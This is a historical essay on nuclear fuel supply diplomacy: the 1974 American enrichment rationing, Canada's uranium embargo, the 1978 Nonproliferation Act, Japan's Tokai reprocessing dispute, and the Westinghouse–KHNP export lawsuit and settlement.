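Europe had already run into the new policy. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which bought reactor fuel for its member countries, could receive American enriched uranium up to a ceiling that Congress approved. The AEC had reserved enough plant capacity to cover the whole ceiling until an amendment of September 1972. After that, it would supply a customer only if it had spare capacity when the customer signed. That December it also stopped offering requirements contracts, while Euratom was still negotiating five of them. *Proposed Amendment to Euratom Cooperation Act of 1958* (1973),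 the record of a hearing before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, includes the European Communities' complaint that the situation had "changed abruptly". By then seven European reactors were waiting for about 85 tonnes of uranium-235, and about 20 tonnes remained under the ceiling. Congress raised the ceiling that August.

### Signing stops

The AEC measured its capacity by the power stations it could fuel, which came to about 290,000 megawatts, counting upgrades still under way. It could raise this to about 320,000 by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. Leaving 0.3 per cent instead of 0.2 cuts the enrichment work for a kilogram of 3 per cent fuel from about 4.3 SWU to 3.4, but takes about a fifth more natural uranium, which the customers had to provide.

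GAO found that by 30 June 1974 the AEC had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and held requests for another 91,000. The total of 364,000 was 44,000 megawatts more than the AEC could supply even after the stretch. It had stopped signing contracts on 9 June.

The AEC made an exception for the Middle East. President Richard Nixon had promised enrichment contracts to Iran in May, and to Egypt and Israel on a tour of the region in June. During the suspension the AEC signed for one Egyptian reactor, one Israeli reactor and two Iranian ones, while 93 other requests waited. Just before signing, Iran had the AEC raise each of its two contracts to between 1,000 and 1,200 megawatts because it planned to fuel four smaller reactors with them. The AEC later insisted on one reactor per contract, but Iran kept the larger quantities. Each of the four contracts would lapse unless its buyer concluded a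 new agreement for cooperation by 30 September 1975 or a later agreed date.

These contracts covered about 3,500 megawatts, less than a tenth of the shortfall, so they did not cause the rationing. But anyone in the queue could see that a presidential promise counted for more than an early application, and the Brazilians complained about this later that year.

### Who got the firm contracts

The agreements for cooperation promised foreign countries "equitable access" to American enrichment, and the AEC had told Congress and foreign governments that this meant first come, first served. Japanese utilities had applied early, while most of the European requests arrived in the last month. Following that order strictly would have given Japan nearly everything it asked for and Western Europe a single firm contract. One American applicant, Puerto Rico's power authority, would also have missed out.

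Senior officials from the AEC, the State Department and the White House considered the alternatives and recommended keeping to the order of application. After further talks with the State Department, the AEC departed from that order. It took six firm contracts out of Japan's allocation and gave two to France, two to West Germany, one to Spain and one to Puerto Rico. It also moved Mexico up the list because of an earlier promise made through the IAEA. The table shows the outcome. Some of its figures were calculated by subtraction from GAO's totals.

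| Customers | Requests pending | Firm contracts in strict order of application | Firm contracts after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Western Europe | 33 | 1 | 6 |
| United States, including Puerto Rico | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Other countries | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 93 | 46 | 48 |

The AEC gave firm contracts for 33 foreign requests and offered conditional ones for the other 45, which would take effect only if American regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. The 44,000 megawatts that the AEC hoped to gain from plutonium equaled the shortfall. Foreign customers thus depended on a domestic ruling about plutonium, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to delay recycling until there were adequate safeguards.

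On 6 August 1974, the day the AEC announced the allocation and three days before he left office, Nixon promised that the United States would fulfil the conditional contracts "in any event". The promise had little basis, because the AEC's chairman had testified that it would sign nothing that required a new government plant without approval from the administration and Congress, and no private company had committed itself to building one. Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the US Department of Energy, found that customers signed only 27 of the 45 contracts. By the end of 1977 they had given up all but two, both South Korean, which had become ordinary firm contracts.

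### Why equal treatment was worth something

According to GAO, American officials supported the old rule because they thought that any order other than the date of application could look like deliberate favouritism, and that preferring some customers would weaken American assurances of dependable supply. They regarded non-discrimination as "a major asset" in American nuclear diplomacy.

A queue is useful because outsiders can check it. A Japanese utility that knew its place in line could estimate its chances of being supplied without knowing anything about American foreign policy. After August 1974, it also had to guess how the State Department ranked Japan against France.

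The AEC's chairman testified that following strict order would have distributed the remaining capacity inequitably, and it would have been awkward to present one firm contract for all of Western Europe as equal access. But the countries that gained contracts were already preparing to get enrichment elsewhere. France and Spain were partners in one European enrichment project, and West Germany was a partner in another. The AEC took the contracts from Japan, the customer with the fewest alternatives, which had only a longer-term research effort. GAO does not say that officials moved the contracts to keep customers who might leave, though a supplier worried about losing business might well do so.

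GAO was more concerned about the effect on American influence. The United States had been the main supplier of enriched uranium since the 1950s, and this had contributed significantly to its influence over other countries' nuclear policies, especially on the spread of weapons. The 1973 oil embargo had made governments anxious about energy, and the AEC's announcement that it would sign no more long-term contracts gave its customers a reason to find alternatives. GAO warned that they were turning to their own plants or to the Soviet Union, and that Washington might lose export income and its leverage in nonproliferation.

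### Shortage, protection or leverage

The 1974 shortage was partly an artefact of the AEC's own rules. At the June 1973 hearing, an AEC official said the three plants were using 3 to 4 million kilowatts of electricity, out of 6 million at full load. They lacked uncommitted capacity for the years around 1980, and that shortfall depended on reactors that nobody had built yet. Because an idle reactor cost far more than spare fuel, utilities ordered enough for every reactor they might build. The AEC treated those precautionary orders as firm demand.

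In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), a meeting transcript, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky asked whether it had not been clear that customers could never take the fuel at the rate they had contracted for. Bill Voigt, who ran enrichment at the Department of Energy, agreed that it had. In 1975 the government had let customers postpone or cancel without charge. By then the rush had also spread to natural uranium, because utilities with fixed enrichment contracts had to find uranium to put through the plants. Uranium's spot price doubled in 1974 and again in 1975, and Neff and Jacoby count the new enrichment contracts among the main causes.

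The AEC was also protecting American industry. It gave every domestic applicant a firm contract. Under a 1964 law meant to keep American uranium mines in business, it refused to enrich foreign uranium for use in American reactors. It stopped taking orders partly to leave the market after 1982 to private American companies.

The policy made no sense as a way of protecting exports, though. At the 1973 hearing, Representative Craig Hosmer argued for winning 80 per cent of an overseas enrichment market that he thought would be worth $1.5 billion a year by 1988. A government with that aim would have built another plant. The AEC instead waited for private companies to build one, and none did. The only serious consortium lost two of its three members, mainly over finance.

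In June 1975 President Gerald Ford asked Congress to let the government support private uranium enrichment companies, with a total liability of up to $8 billion. One group offered to build the next plant. GAO's *Evaluation of the Administration's Proposal for Government Assistance* recommended rejecting the offer because the government would have carried most of the risk until the plant was working. GAO found that the government could add the same capacity to one of its existing plants for $2.1 billion, while the private plant would cost $2.7 billion. Congress rejected the bill in 1976, and the government did not offer new long-term contracts until 1978.

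Nixon used the Middle East contracts as diplomatic gifts, so "deliberate leverage" describes them well. It describes the treatment of Europe and Japan much less well. GAO mentions no concession that Washington asked of either in return for a firm contract. Officials could also have freed capacity by canceling contracts with foreign customers, but they rejected this as drastic and unreasonable.

Some foreign reactor manufacturers initially thought the eight-year rule was meant to hurry utilities into ordering American reactors. Neff and Jacoby add that it could also have looked like an attempt to tie up customers before the European plants were ready to compete. They think the rule is better explained by the wish to hand enrichment to private industry and to plan capacity further ahead. The closure of the order book supports their explanation, since a supplier trying to capture the market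 would not have turned customers away just as rivals were looking for orders.

### How Europe came to build its own plants

The clearest use of enrichment as leverage came earlier. At the end of 1954, France and Britain began negotiating over a French plant that would use gaseous diffusion, the method American plants used. The United States objected, citing a wartime secrecy agreement with Britain, and the talks collapsed early in 1955. France then pressed its partners in the planned Euratom to build a joint plant. The United States offered Western Europe plenty of enriched uranium at a low price. It could do this because its plants had far more capacity than its weapons programme needed. According to SIPRI, this offer was the main reason the joint project stalled.

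Representative Chet Holifield, a member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, said openly in 1973 that by selling at a reasonable price and on equal terms, the United States had tried to avoid having "enrichment plants all over the world making bomb material". The policy worked in most of Europe, where cheap fuel removed the commercial case for building a plant. France also had a military reason to build one, and in 1960 it decided on a diffusion plant at Pierrelatte, which produced highly enriched uranium for its hydrogen bomb.

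The centrifuge then made it easier for other countries to enter the enrichment business. GAO estimated in 1975 that a diffusion plant needed a capacity of at least about 9 million SWU a year to be economic, and a plant that size used some 2,500 megawatts of electricity. Centrifuge plants could start small and expand. American, British, Dutch and West German scientists were all working on centrifuges in the late 1950s. In 1960 the AEC classified the American research because centrifuges could help other countries make weapons, and it asked the three European governments to classify theirs.

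Work continued in secret. In 1966 West Germany and Italy revived the idea of a common European plant, but neither Britain nor France would let the Germans see its diffusion technology. Centrifuges avoided that problem because Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each developed their own. The three countries announced their cooperation at the end of 1968 and in 1970 signed the Treaty of Almelo, which established Urenco. They wanted an enrichment service independent of the United States. Any of the three governments could veto a transfer of the technology.

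In 1971, after the Soviet Union had begun selling enrichment to Western Europe, the United States offered to share diffusion technology with a multinational plant in Europe. Neff and Jacoby report that the terms seemed to give the United States more knowledge of European technology than Europe would get in return. Washington also wanted to protect American companies as component suppliers and to keep access to every market for its own enrichment. The conditions seem to have confirmed European suspicions that American security concerns were a cover for commercial ambition, and the offer came to nothing.

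France meanwhile looked for partners who would pay for a large diffusion plant and buy its output. Its atomic energy commission set up a study group called Eurodif, which the three Urenco countries left in May 1973. The remaining members turned it into a company that year and decided in 1974 to build at Tricastin, in southern France. They designed the plant for 10.8 million SWU a year, enough for about a hundred large reactors. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and Iran took over its 10 per cent share the following year. France held just over half of the company, and the other shareholders were Italy, Belgium and Spain. Iran, which already had two of the American contracts that Nixon had promised, now part-owned a competitor to the American enrichment plants.

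### Whether rationing created the European plants

European governments were already developing competing enrichment plants when the American order book closed in 1974, contrary to Montange's claim that the closing forced foreign governments to do so. The Treaty of Almelo was four years old, and Eurodif had been a company since 1973. French utilities had covered their needs until the early 1980s with firm American contracts, and the AEC told Congress in March 1973 that they planned to rely on plants with French participation after that.

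The AEC's Brussels office reported in March 1974, three months before the suspension, that European utilities had little interest in long-term American contracts. Urenco and Eurodif were firming up their plans, and the utilities wanted to remain free to order from them. Few had yet decided to build reactors that would need fuel in the years the American contracts would cover. At the end of May the AEC expected European contract requests for only seven reactors.

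A month later it had 33. GAO could not fully account for the rush but suggested several causes. Urenco had fallen behind schedule. After the oil crisis, France had expanded its planned reactor programme to 50,000 megawatts by 1985, so its share of Eurodif would no longer be enough. Some utilities feared that uranium-exporting countries would refuse to sell natural uranium without enrichment. Europeans turned to the Americans in June 1974 because their own plants looked late or too small, and they wanted both sources as insurance.

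The weaker claim that the AEC's suspension helped Eurodif find customers is more plausible, since Eurodif was a financial gamble and needed them. Of the 33 Western European requests, 27 got only conditional contracts, and for the next four years no utility could order new long-term enrichment from the American government. GAO said only that this may have encouraged foreign suppliers. The oil embargo pushed governments in the same direction during the same months, so the effect is hard to isolate. Neither GAO nor Montange provides evidence that investors or customers committed to Urenco or Eurodif because of the suspension.

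The new contract terms may have mattered more than the suspension because they came earlier. European utilities learned in December 1972 that the AEC could change its offer in the middle of a negotiation, and Eurodif became a company the following year. But Europeans had wanted independence before either event, because their one supplier would sell them the fuel but not the means of making it. The rationing gave them another reason to continue the effort they had already begun.

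### The fall in the American share

By 1979 the United States, which had held a near-monopoly on enrichment in the early 1970s, was losing customers. Voigt told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that since June 1978 utilities had cancelled American enrichment contracts, worth about $1 billion in total, for six German reactors and one Spanish reactor. The Germans had gone to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif.

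Price does not explain these cancellations, because the American price of $88.65 per SWU was, by Voigt's estimate, $20 to $30 below the European one. Buying in Europe cost the owner of a large reactor an extra $2 million to $3 million a year. Gilinsky suggested that the Germans were simply keeping Urenco's order book full, and Voigt accepted that the German government had put some pressure on the utilities. The utilities had also told Voigt they doubted they could get the fuel out of the United States, a worry that came more from the 1978 nonproliferation law than from the 1974 rationing. Once a government had paid for an enrichment plant, it had its own reasons to steer orders there, and a better American offer could not easily win them back.

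The price advantage did not last either. In 1984 the Department of Energy promised to lower its prices, but the new ceiling of $135 per SWU was still more than three times the 1975 charge. Montange mainly blames the demand forecasts. The government had spent billions on capacity for reactors that utilities then cancelled, and it had agreed to buy so much electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, that it owed more than $1 billion for power it never used. The strong dollar raised the price further for foreign buyers.

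In 1985 the enrichment plants serving the non-communist world could produce 41.5 million SWU a year, and customers wanted about 22 million. About three quarters of the idle capacity was American. If the American plants had reached the 27 to 29 million SWU planned for their upgrades, they were selling some 12 to 14 million, or roughly 55 to 65 per cent of the market. Much of that went to American utilities, so the American share of foreign orders must have been lower. The last of the three US government plants, at Paducah in Kentucky, stopped enriching uranium in 2013.

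GAO's warning about lost influence was partly right, since Brazil could later turn to West Germany when Washington refused it fuel. But the new suppliers also cared about proliferation. Britain and the Netherlands had used their Urenco veto against Brazil, and multinational ownership made it harder for any one government to misuse a plant. The weakness of multinational ownership was that it gave many people access to the technology. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor on the Urenco project, copied centrifuge designs and took them home, and Pakistan used them to make uranium for its bombs.

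## Changing the conditions of signed uranium contracts

A supplier that tightens its safety conditions has to decide whether to apply them to existing contracts. A buyer that has not yet signed can look elsewhere if it dislikes the new conditions, but one with an existing contract has usually already built its reactor. Between 1974 and 1978, Canada and then the United States applied new terms to existing agreements, and their customers had to accept them, negotiate an exemption or find other fuel.

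Because the contracts were long, the risk of a change mattered even to buyers whose terms had stayed the same. The American enrichment contracts of 1973 ran for at least eighteen years from signature to the last delivery. As a hypothetical example, if a utility saw a 5 per cent chance each year that its supplier would add a condition, the chance of at least one new condition over eighteen years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 per cent. Such a utility would want a second supplier even if it thought the first was sincere.

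Leaving old contracts unchanged also had a drawback, because fuel sold under them would keep producing plutonium for decades on terms that the suppliers no longer thought safe.

### Canada's embargo

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied on India's promise of peaceful use. India maintained that a peaceful explosion was a peaceful use. Canada considered the test a breach and ended nuclear cooperation with India. According to Neff and Jacoby, the two governments had disagreed about the meaning of the promise before the test, so Canada already knew that its wording was weak.

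In December 1974 Canada asked its uranium customers to renegotiate and said the new conditions would apply to existing contracts. Its demands came to include IAEA inspection, a ban on every kind of nuclear explosion, and Canadian consent for reprocessing and for transfers to other countries. Argentina agreed, but Switzerland, Japan and the Euratom countries did not. Canada extended its one-year deadline twice, by six months each time, and stopped shipments at the end of 1976. It also announced that it would approve new contracts only for countries that had joined the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards.

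Euratom was especially difficult because nuclear material moves freely among its members. Uranium sold to West Germany could end up in France, which had not signed the NPT and had not yet agreed to IAEA checks. Canada wanted to keep its uranium out of France until France agreed to the checks. The Europeans answered that Canada had to deal with Euratom as a whole, although most of the contracts had not gone through Euratom.

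The embargo soon caused trouble for West Germany. *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*, a February 1977 news report in the Papers Past archive, says the country needed the Canadian uranium by a fixed date to ship it to the Soviet Union for enrichment. But no reactor was about to stop. Neff and Jacoby calculate that losing a uranium delivery would not reduce electricity output for nearly two years, and that most of the main nuclear countries could have run for three to six years without new uranium. Canadian officials said they had checked that the embargo would not directly affect anyone's energy supply.

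Canada was losing money because the embargo held up contracts worth more than $300 million, and by March 1977 the uranium industry was pressing for a settlement. Late that year the trade minister said Canada was waking up to the "commercial realities" of its safeguards policy. Canada therefore had little leverage, and would have had a lot only if the embargo had lasted longer than the buyers' stocks.

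The embargo ended after about a year. Canada and the United States first dealt with "double labelling", in which Canadian uranium enriched in an American plant carried both governments' conditions. The United States agreed to consult Canada before releasing such material. In January 1978, Japan then gave Canada the right to approve safeguards on reprocessing, enrichment, storage and retransfer.

Euratom got easier terms. Under the settlement of 16 January 1978, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978), Euratom only had to notify and consult Canada before reprocessing Canadian uranium or enriching it beyond 20 per cent. This requirement applied retroactively to material delivered since 20 December 1974. Canadian uranium could enter France for enrichment or reprocessing, provided it left afterwards. Canada limited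 its deliveries broadly to Euratom's current needs, which prevented large stockpiles. The two sides postponed the question of a Canadian veto until after the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a roughly two-year study that President Carter had just launched.

Japan had joined the NPT and opened all its nuclear plants to IAEA inspection, yet it accepted stricter terms than a bloc that included France, which had done neither. The difference is hard to explain by the risk of weapons proliferation and easier to explain by the bargaining strength of nine countries negotiating together.

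### The American law of 1978

Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. Congress passed it out of alarm at French and German sales of sensitive nuclear plants, as well as at India's nuclear test. The act added three main requirements to the conditions of American supply.

The Act made full-scope safeguards a condition of exporting reactors and fuel to any country without nuclear weapons, after a transition of about two years. NPT members had already accepted these safeguards, so the clause affected countries outside the treaty, including India, Brazil and South Africa, some of which had American reactors running or under construction.

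New agreements for cooperation had to bar reprocessing "without the prior approval of the United States". This consent right also covered fuel from elsewhere if a customer used it in an American-supplied reactor. Officials deciding on a request had to consider "timely warning", meaning whether they would learn of a diversion early enough for governments to respond before the country could finish a weapon. Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (2022) argues that Congress meant the government to keep this right rather than sign it away for long periods.

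Congress applied the new standard retroactively, to agreements whose terms other governments thought were settled. The U.S. Code's *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation* required the president to start "immediately" on bringing existing agreements up to that standard. A partner could not avoid the change by keeping its old agreement, because the consent right was also a test for each export.

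In return, the Act called for proposals for a reserve of low-enriched uranium, from which countries with strict nonproliferation policies could buy if their supply failed. The Act was also supposed to make licensing predictable, but Neff and Jacoby doubted that it would, because many cases would not meet the general conditions and would need an exemption. Exemptions could involve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the president and Congress. Countries outside the NPT had the least certainty, though fuel assurances might have helped most with them.

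Even a complete agreement for cooperation does not guarantee fuel supplies. It authorises cooperation, but each export still needs a licence (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Europe and the yearly waivers

The American agreements with Euratom gave the United States no right of consent over reprocessing. The Act gave Euratom about a month to agree to talks, and if it did, trade could continue until 10 March 1980. NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium* reported on the day of the deadline that the nine member countries might miss it and face an embargo. They agreed only in July 1978, on the understanding that the talks would not cover reprocessing, the main subject of the dispute, or anything else INFCE was studying until INFCE had finished.

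By early 1980 the two sides had met twice. In *Exports of Nuclear Fuels*, Carter (1980) told Congress that he would waive the requirement for Europe for another year. His own nonproliferation law allowed this only if he found that stopping cooperation would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. Carter, who had made nonproliferation a campaign issue, found both, and added that continued supply was essential to show that the United States was a reliable partner.

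His successors renewed the waiver every year through 1995. Europe could wait because it had its own growing enrichment supply from Eurodif and Urenco, and American officials knew it. France, Britain and West Germany also had a serious objection on the merits, since they had built their long-term energy plans around plutonium and did not want an American official to approve each step.

The United States and Euratom signed a new agreement in November 1995, which came into force the next April. It gave Washington the consent right but also granted long-term advance approval for reprocessing in Euratom's listed plants. American officials had outlined this exchange in a 1980 strategy paper, released by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The paper proposed giving Euratom and Japan approval for several years at a time, within defined reactor programmes. On the Brookings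 reading of the Act, Congress had wanted to prevent just such an arrangement. The agreement's defenders could reply that the alternative was more waivers and no consent right.

### Japan's plant at Tokai

Japan had just finished a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai, at a cost of about $200 million, when Carter took office in January 1977. The State Department acknowledged in a 1980 briefing paper, *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, that Washington had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build it. In this case the United States needed no new law, because an existing agreement allowed Japan to reprocess American-supplied fuel only after both governments had determined that safeguards would work at the plant. The Carter administration was unwilling to make that finding for full-scale operation.

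American officials worried that a government could end inspections once it had separated the plutonium. According to The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013), an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat in February 1977 that plutonium from ordinary power reactors could be used in bombs, though many engineers thought otherwise. A few weeks earlier in Tokyo, Vice President Mondale had called reprocessing plants "simply bomb factories".

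Japan argued from its energy needs. It depended heavily on Middle Eastern oil and hoped to reduce that dependence with breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn. Costello (2003), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, traces the argument through papers from Carter's presidential library. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the matter one of life and death. His envoy, Ryukichi Imai, told American officials that Japan had joined the NPT for the peaceful benefits in Article IV, which Washington now seemed about to deny. Japanese negotiators also complained of discrimination in Europe's favour, although Imai's own proposal was also unequal and would have limited reprocessing to the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Japan.

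A joint team spent two weeks that summer examining fourteen ways to run the plant. In July the *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) reduced them to three.

| Option | What Tokai could do | Estimated extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reprocess a limited amount of fuel normally while testing advanced safeguards | about $15 million |
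| 2 | Reprocess about 70 tons normally, then run a large experiment in coprocessing | up to $380 million |
| 3 | Start only after conversion to coprocessing | up to $400 million |

Coprocessing keeps some uranium mixed with the plutonium, so the plant never produces pure plutonium. This was a modest safeguard, since a country with a suitable facility might separate the mixture in days, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Smith and his colleagues conceded that the third option went far beyond what the safeguards clause was meant for, and they expected Japan to call it unwarranted interference. They recommended the second option, and Carter chose it.

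Japan then won further concessions. Under the agreement of September 1977, it could reprocess 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years and put off the decision on coprocessing. In return, it delayed a plant for converting plutonium into a usable fuel form, on which it had already paid a West German firm $5 million. It also agreed to make no major move towards a much larger reprocessing plant during INFCE. Takeda (2010) describes Washington as giving up technical changes to the existing reprocessing plant in exchange for Japanese restraint on plutonium.

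American controls then loosened in steps. By November 1980 Japan had reprocessed about 79 tonnes. In October 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to let Tokai run up to its design capacity of 210 tonnes a year (*Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). The two governments also promised to work out "long-term, predictable and reliable" arrangements. A 1987 agreement gave Japan advance consent to reprocess.

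### What the Fuel Cycle Evaluation concluded

Carter announced on 7 April 1977 that the United States would indefinitely defer its own commercial reprocessing, and he invited other governments to study alternatives. About fifty countries took part in the resulting study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), which ended in early 1980. Washington hoped it would find ways of using nuclear power that kept weapons material out of reach, and persuade other governments that they did not need plutonium yet.

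It did neither, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018). The participants did not rank fuel cycles by proliferation risk, and they found no technical fix that would remove or reduce the risk from reprocessing. Nor did they all accept the American view that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors was uneconomic. An American official complained that the Europeans had insisted on the "intellectually dishonest" conclusion that separated plutonium was not much riskier than used fuel. The official was right on the technical point, since used fuel cannot be used in a bomb until someone reprocesses it.

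The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) was useful mainly because it let Canada and Euratom, the United States and Euratom, and the United States and Japan postpone a dispute that none of them could settle in 1977. The delay also let Japan and Europe continue their nuclear programmes.

Carter's doubts about plutonium economics held up well. In 1980 a Japanese research institute concluded that the country did not need its second reprocessing plant. Monju, the breeder reactor at the centre of Japan's plans, ran for about 250 days in more than twenty years before the government decided in 2016 to close it. By 2017 Japan owned some 48 tons of separated plutonium with no clearly defined use. But Japan had questioned who should make the decision, and being right about costs did not entitle the United States to make it.

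### Were the new terms meant to protect American sales?

Buyers had some grounds to suspect a commercial motive. In April 1977, Carter announced a policy that discouraged the use of plutonium and promised more American enrichment capacity and new contracts. A utility that gave up recycling plutonium would need more enriched uranium, so the United States stood to gain customers if utilities followed its advice. In answer to a reporter, Carter also suggested that he would withhold fuel from countries that did not share the American commitment to nonproliferation.

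In 1980 Gerald Oplinger, of the National Security Council staff, wrote that more than half of the used fuel available to the new French and British reprocessing plants was under American control. He argued that strict use of the consent right would make those plants "a much more dubious commercial venture". The British and French governments had feared something like this, because they were selling reprocessing to Japan at a high premium and Japan was paying 27 per cent of the construction costs. But Oplinger wanted to prevent a surplus of several hundred tons of plutonium, and no American company would have taken over the work.

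The strongest evidence against a sales motive is that the United States deferred its own reprocessing. Carter kept the Barnwell plant in South Carolina closed, although its owners wanted to run it and it had more than six times Tokai's capacity. American firms also lost business abroad because of the new conditions. General Electric submitted the lowest bid for South Africa's reactors in 1976 but lost to a French group, possibly because it could not guarantee fuel. Fear of the 1978 law contributed to the German and Spanish cancellations of American enrichment contracts. The options paper on Tokai weighs precedent, cost and relations with Japan, but does not mention American reactor or fuel sales.

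Canada's motives were more visibly mixed. It had helped organise a cartel of uranium producers in the early 1970s. *Nuclear Materials and Fuel Cycle Services* (Brittelli, Collier and Vizzini, 1979) lists Canada's safeguards alongside government price approval and a rule reserving uranium for Canadian use. Customers faced stricter safety terms and higher prices from the same government at about the same time. The 1978 settlement with Euratom barred either side from using the agreement to secure "commercial advantages". Still, the embargo cost Canada sales, and the pressure to end it came from the uranium industry, which would have benefited from a scheme to raise prices.

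The complaint that the United States was unreliable had much better support, and it did not depend on doubting American sincerity. Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for nonproliferation, warned in 1980 that Japan and the main Western European allies saw the United States as an "unreliable supplier" whose influence over nuclear trade was shrinking. Some customers had formed that view before the law passed. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began examining sensitive exports more closely in March 1975, many foreigners mistook the resulting delays for an export ban, and a West German minister cited the delays as a reason for energy independence. Spain and Yugoslavia saw the demand to renegotiate as another sign of unreliability.

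Oplinger thought Smith exaggerated the harm. He saw little evidence that the allied governments, as distinct from their nuclear bureaucracies, considered the issue urgent. Robert Gallucci, then on the State Department's policy planning staff, worried that giving way would itself damage U.S. credibility, since other countries would conclude that Washington had not meant what it said in 1977.

### What the new terms gained

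Canada got the clearest result. Euratom accepted a ban on using Canadian material for any nuclear explosive, which removed the ambiguity India had exploited. The bargaining also led to IAEA verification agreements with Britain and the Euratom countries that had no nuclear weapons, while France was still negotiating one. The provisions last as long as any of the material exists, so a customer cannot escape them by ending the contract.

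At Tokai the United States gained time and better inspection. Japan allowed continuous IAEA inspection, tested new monitoring equipment and, from 1981, committed to mixing its plutonium with uranium. These steps improved safeguards at a type of plant that inspectors had little experience with, but they did not stop the build-up of plutonium.

Full-scope safeguards were slower to spread. The United States wanted all the main suppliers to require them, but France and West Germany refused, largely because they hoped to sell to Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, according to the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman (quoted in Gruber, *Violations of Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, 2004). While they refused, a country that rejected the American condition could buy elsewhere. India never accepted it, and France took over the fuel supply for India's American-built reactors at Tarapur in 1982. West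 Germany adopted the condition in 1990 and the other main suppliers followed in 1992. The Act probably helped to establish the standard, but for over a decade it led some customers to buy their fuel from other suppliers.

Most of the concessions had come from Japan and Western Europe, where the risk of a new weapons programme was comparatively low. Smith defended treating such allies more leniently, and pointed out that a rule against discrimination would mean either ending exports or treating Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany. Because of these exceptions, South Korea, whose agreements with Washington bar it from reprocessing, was still asking in 2017 why Japan could reprocess and it could not.

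## Nonproliferation law in today's reactor sales

While South Korea was asking for the same privileges as Japan, it was also selling reactors abroad. In 2009 a consortium led by its state utility, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), won a contract to build four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American export law still applies to Korean reactors because their design is based on an American one, and in 2022 the American reactor maker Westinghouse sued its Korean competitor under that law. The US government has since made an agreement with Saudi Arabia that favours American reactor makers and drops safety conditions it asked of nearly every other recent partner.

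### The rule on nuclear know-how

Part 810, a US Department of Energy regulation, controls nuclear know-how such as reactor designs, technical advice and training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately licenses exports of reactors and fuel. Part 810 rests on a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids anyone to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without the energy secretary's permission. Since reactors make plutonium, the clause covers ordinary power stations.

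Companies may share ordinary reactor technology with destinations on a published list, including Poland and the Czech Republic, as long as they report it. For other destinations, including Saudi Arabia, they must apply for permission. The energy secretary can grant it only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Commerce and Defense.

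The controls can also apply when a foreign company passes on American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes that foreign companies might need American consent to sell Saudi Arabia nuclear equipment containing such technology. The United States can therefore influence a sale even when the seller is foreign.

### Westinghouse's lawsuit

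KEPCO's subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) sells the APR1400, a 1,400-megawatt reactor. Its design is derived from one that South Korea licensed in the 1980s from Combustion Engineering, an American company whose nuclear business Westinghouse later acquired. Westinghouse argued that the APR1400 was still based on its technology and that the Koreans owed it royalties on exports. KHNP replied that its licence let it export without paying Westinghouse or getting its permission, according to KED Global, a Korean business news service.

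Westinghouse sued KEPCO and KHNP in a federal court in Washington in October 2022, days before Poland chose it to build the country's first nuclear power station. It asked the court to stop them from sharing information about their APR1400 reactor with foreign customers unless the Department of Energy authorised it. The court dismissed the suit in September 2023, holding that the Atomic Energy Act leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so a private company cannot sue over a breach of Part 810. The court did not decide whether the reactor contained controlled American technology, and Westinghouse appealed.

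KHNP itself tried to report its bid to build reactors at Dukovany in the Czech Republic to the U.S. Department of Energy, but in January 2023 the department answered that the report had to come from an American person or company. The obvious candidate was Westinghouse, which was bidding for the same contract, so KHNP needed a competitor's help to comply.

A reactor sale to the Czech Republic posed little proliferation risk. The country accepts full-scope safeguards, and the United States trusts it enough to require only a report. That requirement was meant to keep the U.S. government informed, but it gave Westinghouse a way to delay a competitor.

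### The price of the settlement

The companies announced a settlement on 16 January 2025 and agreed to end all their legal actions. They kept the terms secret, but Korean newspapers published them that August. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Provision of Work and Services to Westinghouse for 50 Years*, the 50-year contract requires the Korean companies to buy $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse for each reactor they export and pay it a $175 million technology fee. Westinghouse must also verify South Korea's small modular reactors before export.

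Blue Roof Politics' *Secret Deal Takes the Shine Off South Korea's Nuclear Export* adds that the contract can be renewed indefinitely and that KHNP promised not to export to North America or Europe, except the Czech Republic.

On these figures, Westinghouse receives $350 million in fees and $1.3 billion in orders from the roughly $18 billion contract for the two Czech reactors. The orders cost KHNP less than their face value, since it would have had to buy many of the same goods anyway.

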